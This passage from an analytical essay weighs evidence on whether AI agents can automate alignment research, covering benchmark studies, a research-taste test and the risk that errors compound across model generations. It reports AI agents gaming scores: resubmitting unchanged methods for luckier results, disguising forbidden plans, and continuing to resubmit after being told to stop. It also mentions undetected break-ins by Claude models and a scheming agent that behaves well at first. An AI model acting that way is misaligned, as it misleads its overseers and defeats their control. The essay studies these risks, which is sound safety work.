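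The agents also beat 28 human researchers who had an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the study covered seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so being able to try many methods is a real advantage.

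These results favour Carlsmith's plan to automate empirical work first. They don't weaken the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, which concerns tasks without clear criteria. Chen and colleagues chose the failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. A later version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and replaces a statement that "an objective benchmark" decides whether a fix works with a more modest one about benchmarks chosen in advance. People had chosen those benchmarks, and a new or rare failure may have none.

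The study also fits the claim in *Automation collapse*. The agents mostly refined methods that people had already published. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one approach from 2023. The evidence that the fixes carry over comes from the variety of benchmarks and the secret tests, which people also chose.

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In some, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspected cheating, and it may have missed tricks that it would have considered acceptable.

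In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable AI, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, using about 2,400 examples. Anthropic's full training closed 72% of the gap in the released Opus 4.8. Of the available evidence, this experiment comes closest to testing one link in the chain of agents. It is weaker evidence than the main study because the 65% comes from the same kind of audit whose scores Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. The experiment also measured only the ten failures, whereas the full training has to deal with others too.

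### When there is no good measure

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment from earlier in 2026 in which nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model when the correct answers aren't available. The agents had a single score to raise, the share of the resulting loss in performance that a method recovered. A score of 1 means doing as well as with the correct answers. After 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data. People had defined the score and had the correct answers needed to compute it.

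*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs in which AI judges scored agents on an open-ended task. In one run, the agents noticed that a judge's score varied, so they submitted the same work repeatedly and continued after people told them to stop. In another, the agents accidentally reached the maximum score almost at once. They spent the remaining time designing their own measures and produced a correct and useful result. The first run supports the worry about optimising for approval. The second suggests that agents can sometimes do good research without a fixed target, though people still had to recognise that it was good. Two runs can't show how often either happens.

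Choosing what to research is a more direct test of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. An AI wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

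The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, the best of 19 models guessing independently would reach 60% about four times in ten. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. Reversing the order of the two proposals considerably changed several models' estimates. Baig and colleagues also note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

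TASTE supports Bowkis and colleagues on an important point. Strong performance on general tests did not come with good judgement of research, so developers can't assume that training on work with clear answers will also produce good judgement on work without them.

Baig and colleagues found that the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, when only confident judgements were kept, and rose further when a two-point difference was required. So the 77% applies to the easier cases. Low agreement makes the researchers' approval a poor standard for training an AI, though it doesn't prove that they share a systematic error. It also limits what the test can show, because a model with better judgement than the researchers could get a low score.

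Readers discussing *TASTE* also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models had no comparable chance to debate or search the literature. Both might do better with more time. The result is a reason not to let current models choose research directions unsupervised, but it is weak evidence of what a well-organised group of them could achieve.

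Even where a good measure exists, people may struggle to keep up with the volume of research. Chen and colleagues say their agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. The agents' short papers help readers learn what each agent tried and why, because each agent wrote its paper before seeing any result and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code. None of these experiments tested the further task of deciding what a large body of such results implies about a successor's safety.

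### Errors that people can undo

A mistake is recoverable if someone notices it and can reverse it before it does lasting damage. Bun's new version had 19 known faults that its tests had missed, and the team fixed them. An error in one of Chen and colleagues' experiments wasted about half an hour on one computer chip. When mistakes are recoverable, a process that is often wrong can still be very useful, because people learn from its failures and build a track record that includes them.

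The difference is large over a chain of releases. Let e be the chance that the assessment wrongly clears an agent, and r the chance that people notice and reverse the mistake before it does lasting damage. If these chances are the same and independent at each step, the chance of getting through n releases without lasting damage is

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

Suppose e is 5% and the chain has ten releases.

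| Chance of recovering from a mistake | Chance of ten releases without lasting damage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.5% |

Better recovery can therefore compensate for a mediocre assessment. Without any recovery, the developer would have to reduce e from 5% to about 0.05% to reach 99.5%, and no available evidence could support a number that small.

The chance of recovery will probably fall along the chain. Bowkis and colleagues expect misbehaviour to become harder to detect as agents become more capable, and AISI has already found that some current models are harder to monitor. Detection can already take months. One of the break-ins by Claude models took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. If a similar delay occurred in a chain with a new agent every two months, three more generations would already exist. Withdrawing the faulty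 agent wouldn't be enough, because its research might have shaped the training and safety tests of all three. The developer would have to find out which conclusions depended on that research, much as the owner of a corrupted compiler has to suspect every program it has compiled.

A developer can make recovery easier by keeping older models and records of each experiment, and by repeating important safety research with a model that doesn't descend from the suspect one. It can also release an agent to a few users first, with limited permissions. These steps help only if the agent's failures show up early and on a small scale. A scheming agent could behave well at first, as Jia Tan did before adding a backdoor to xz.

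The stakes also depend on how people use a result. If Sonnet 5's 2,400 examples had left a serious flaw in the early version of Opus 4.8, Anthropic could have discarded that version. The same 65% score would need much stronger support if it were the main reason for releasing a model that would train the next one.
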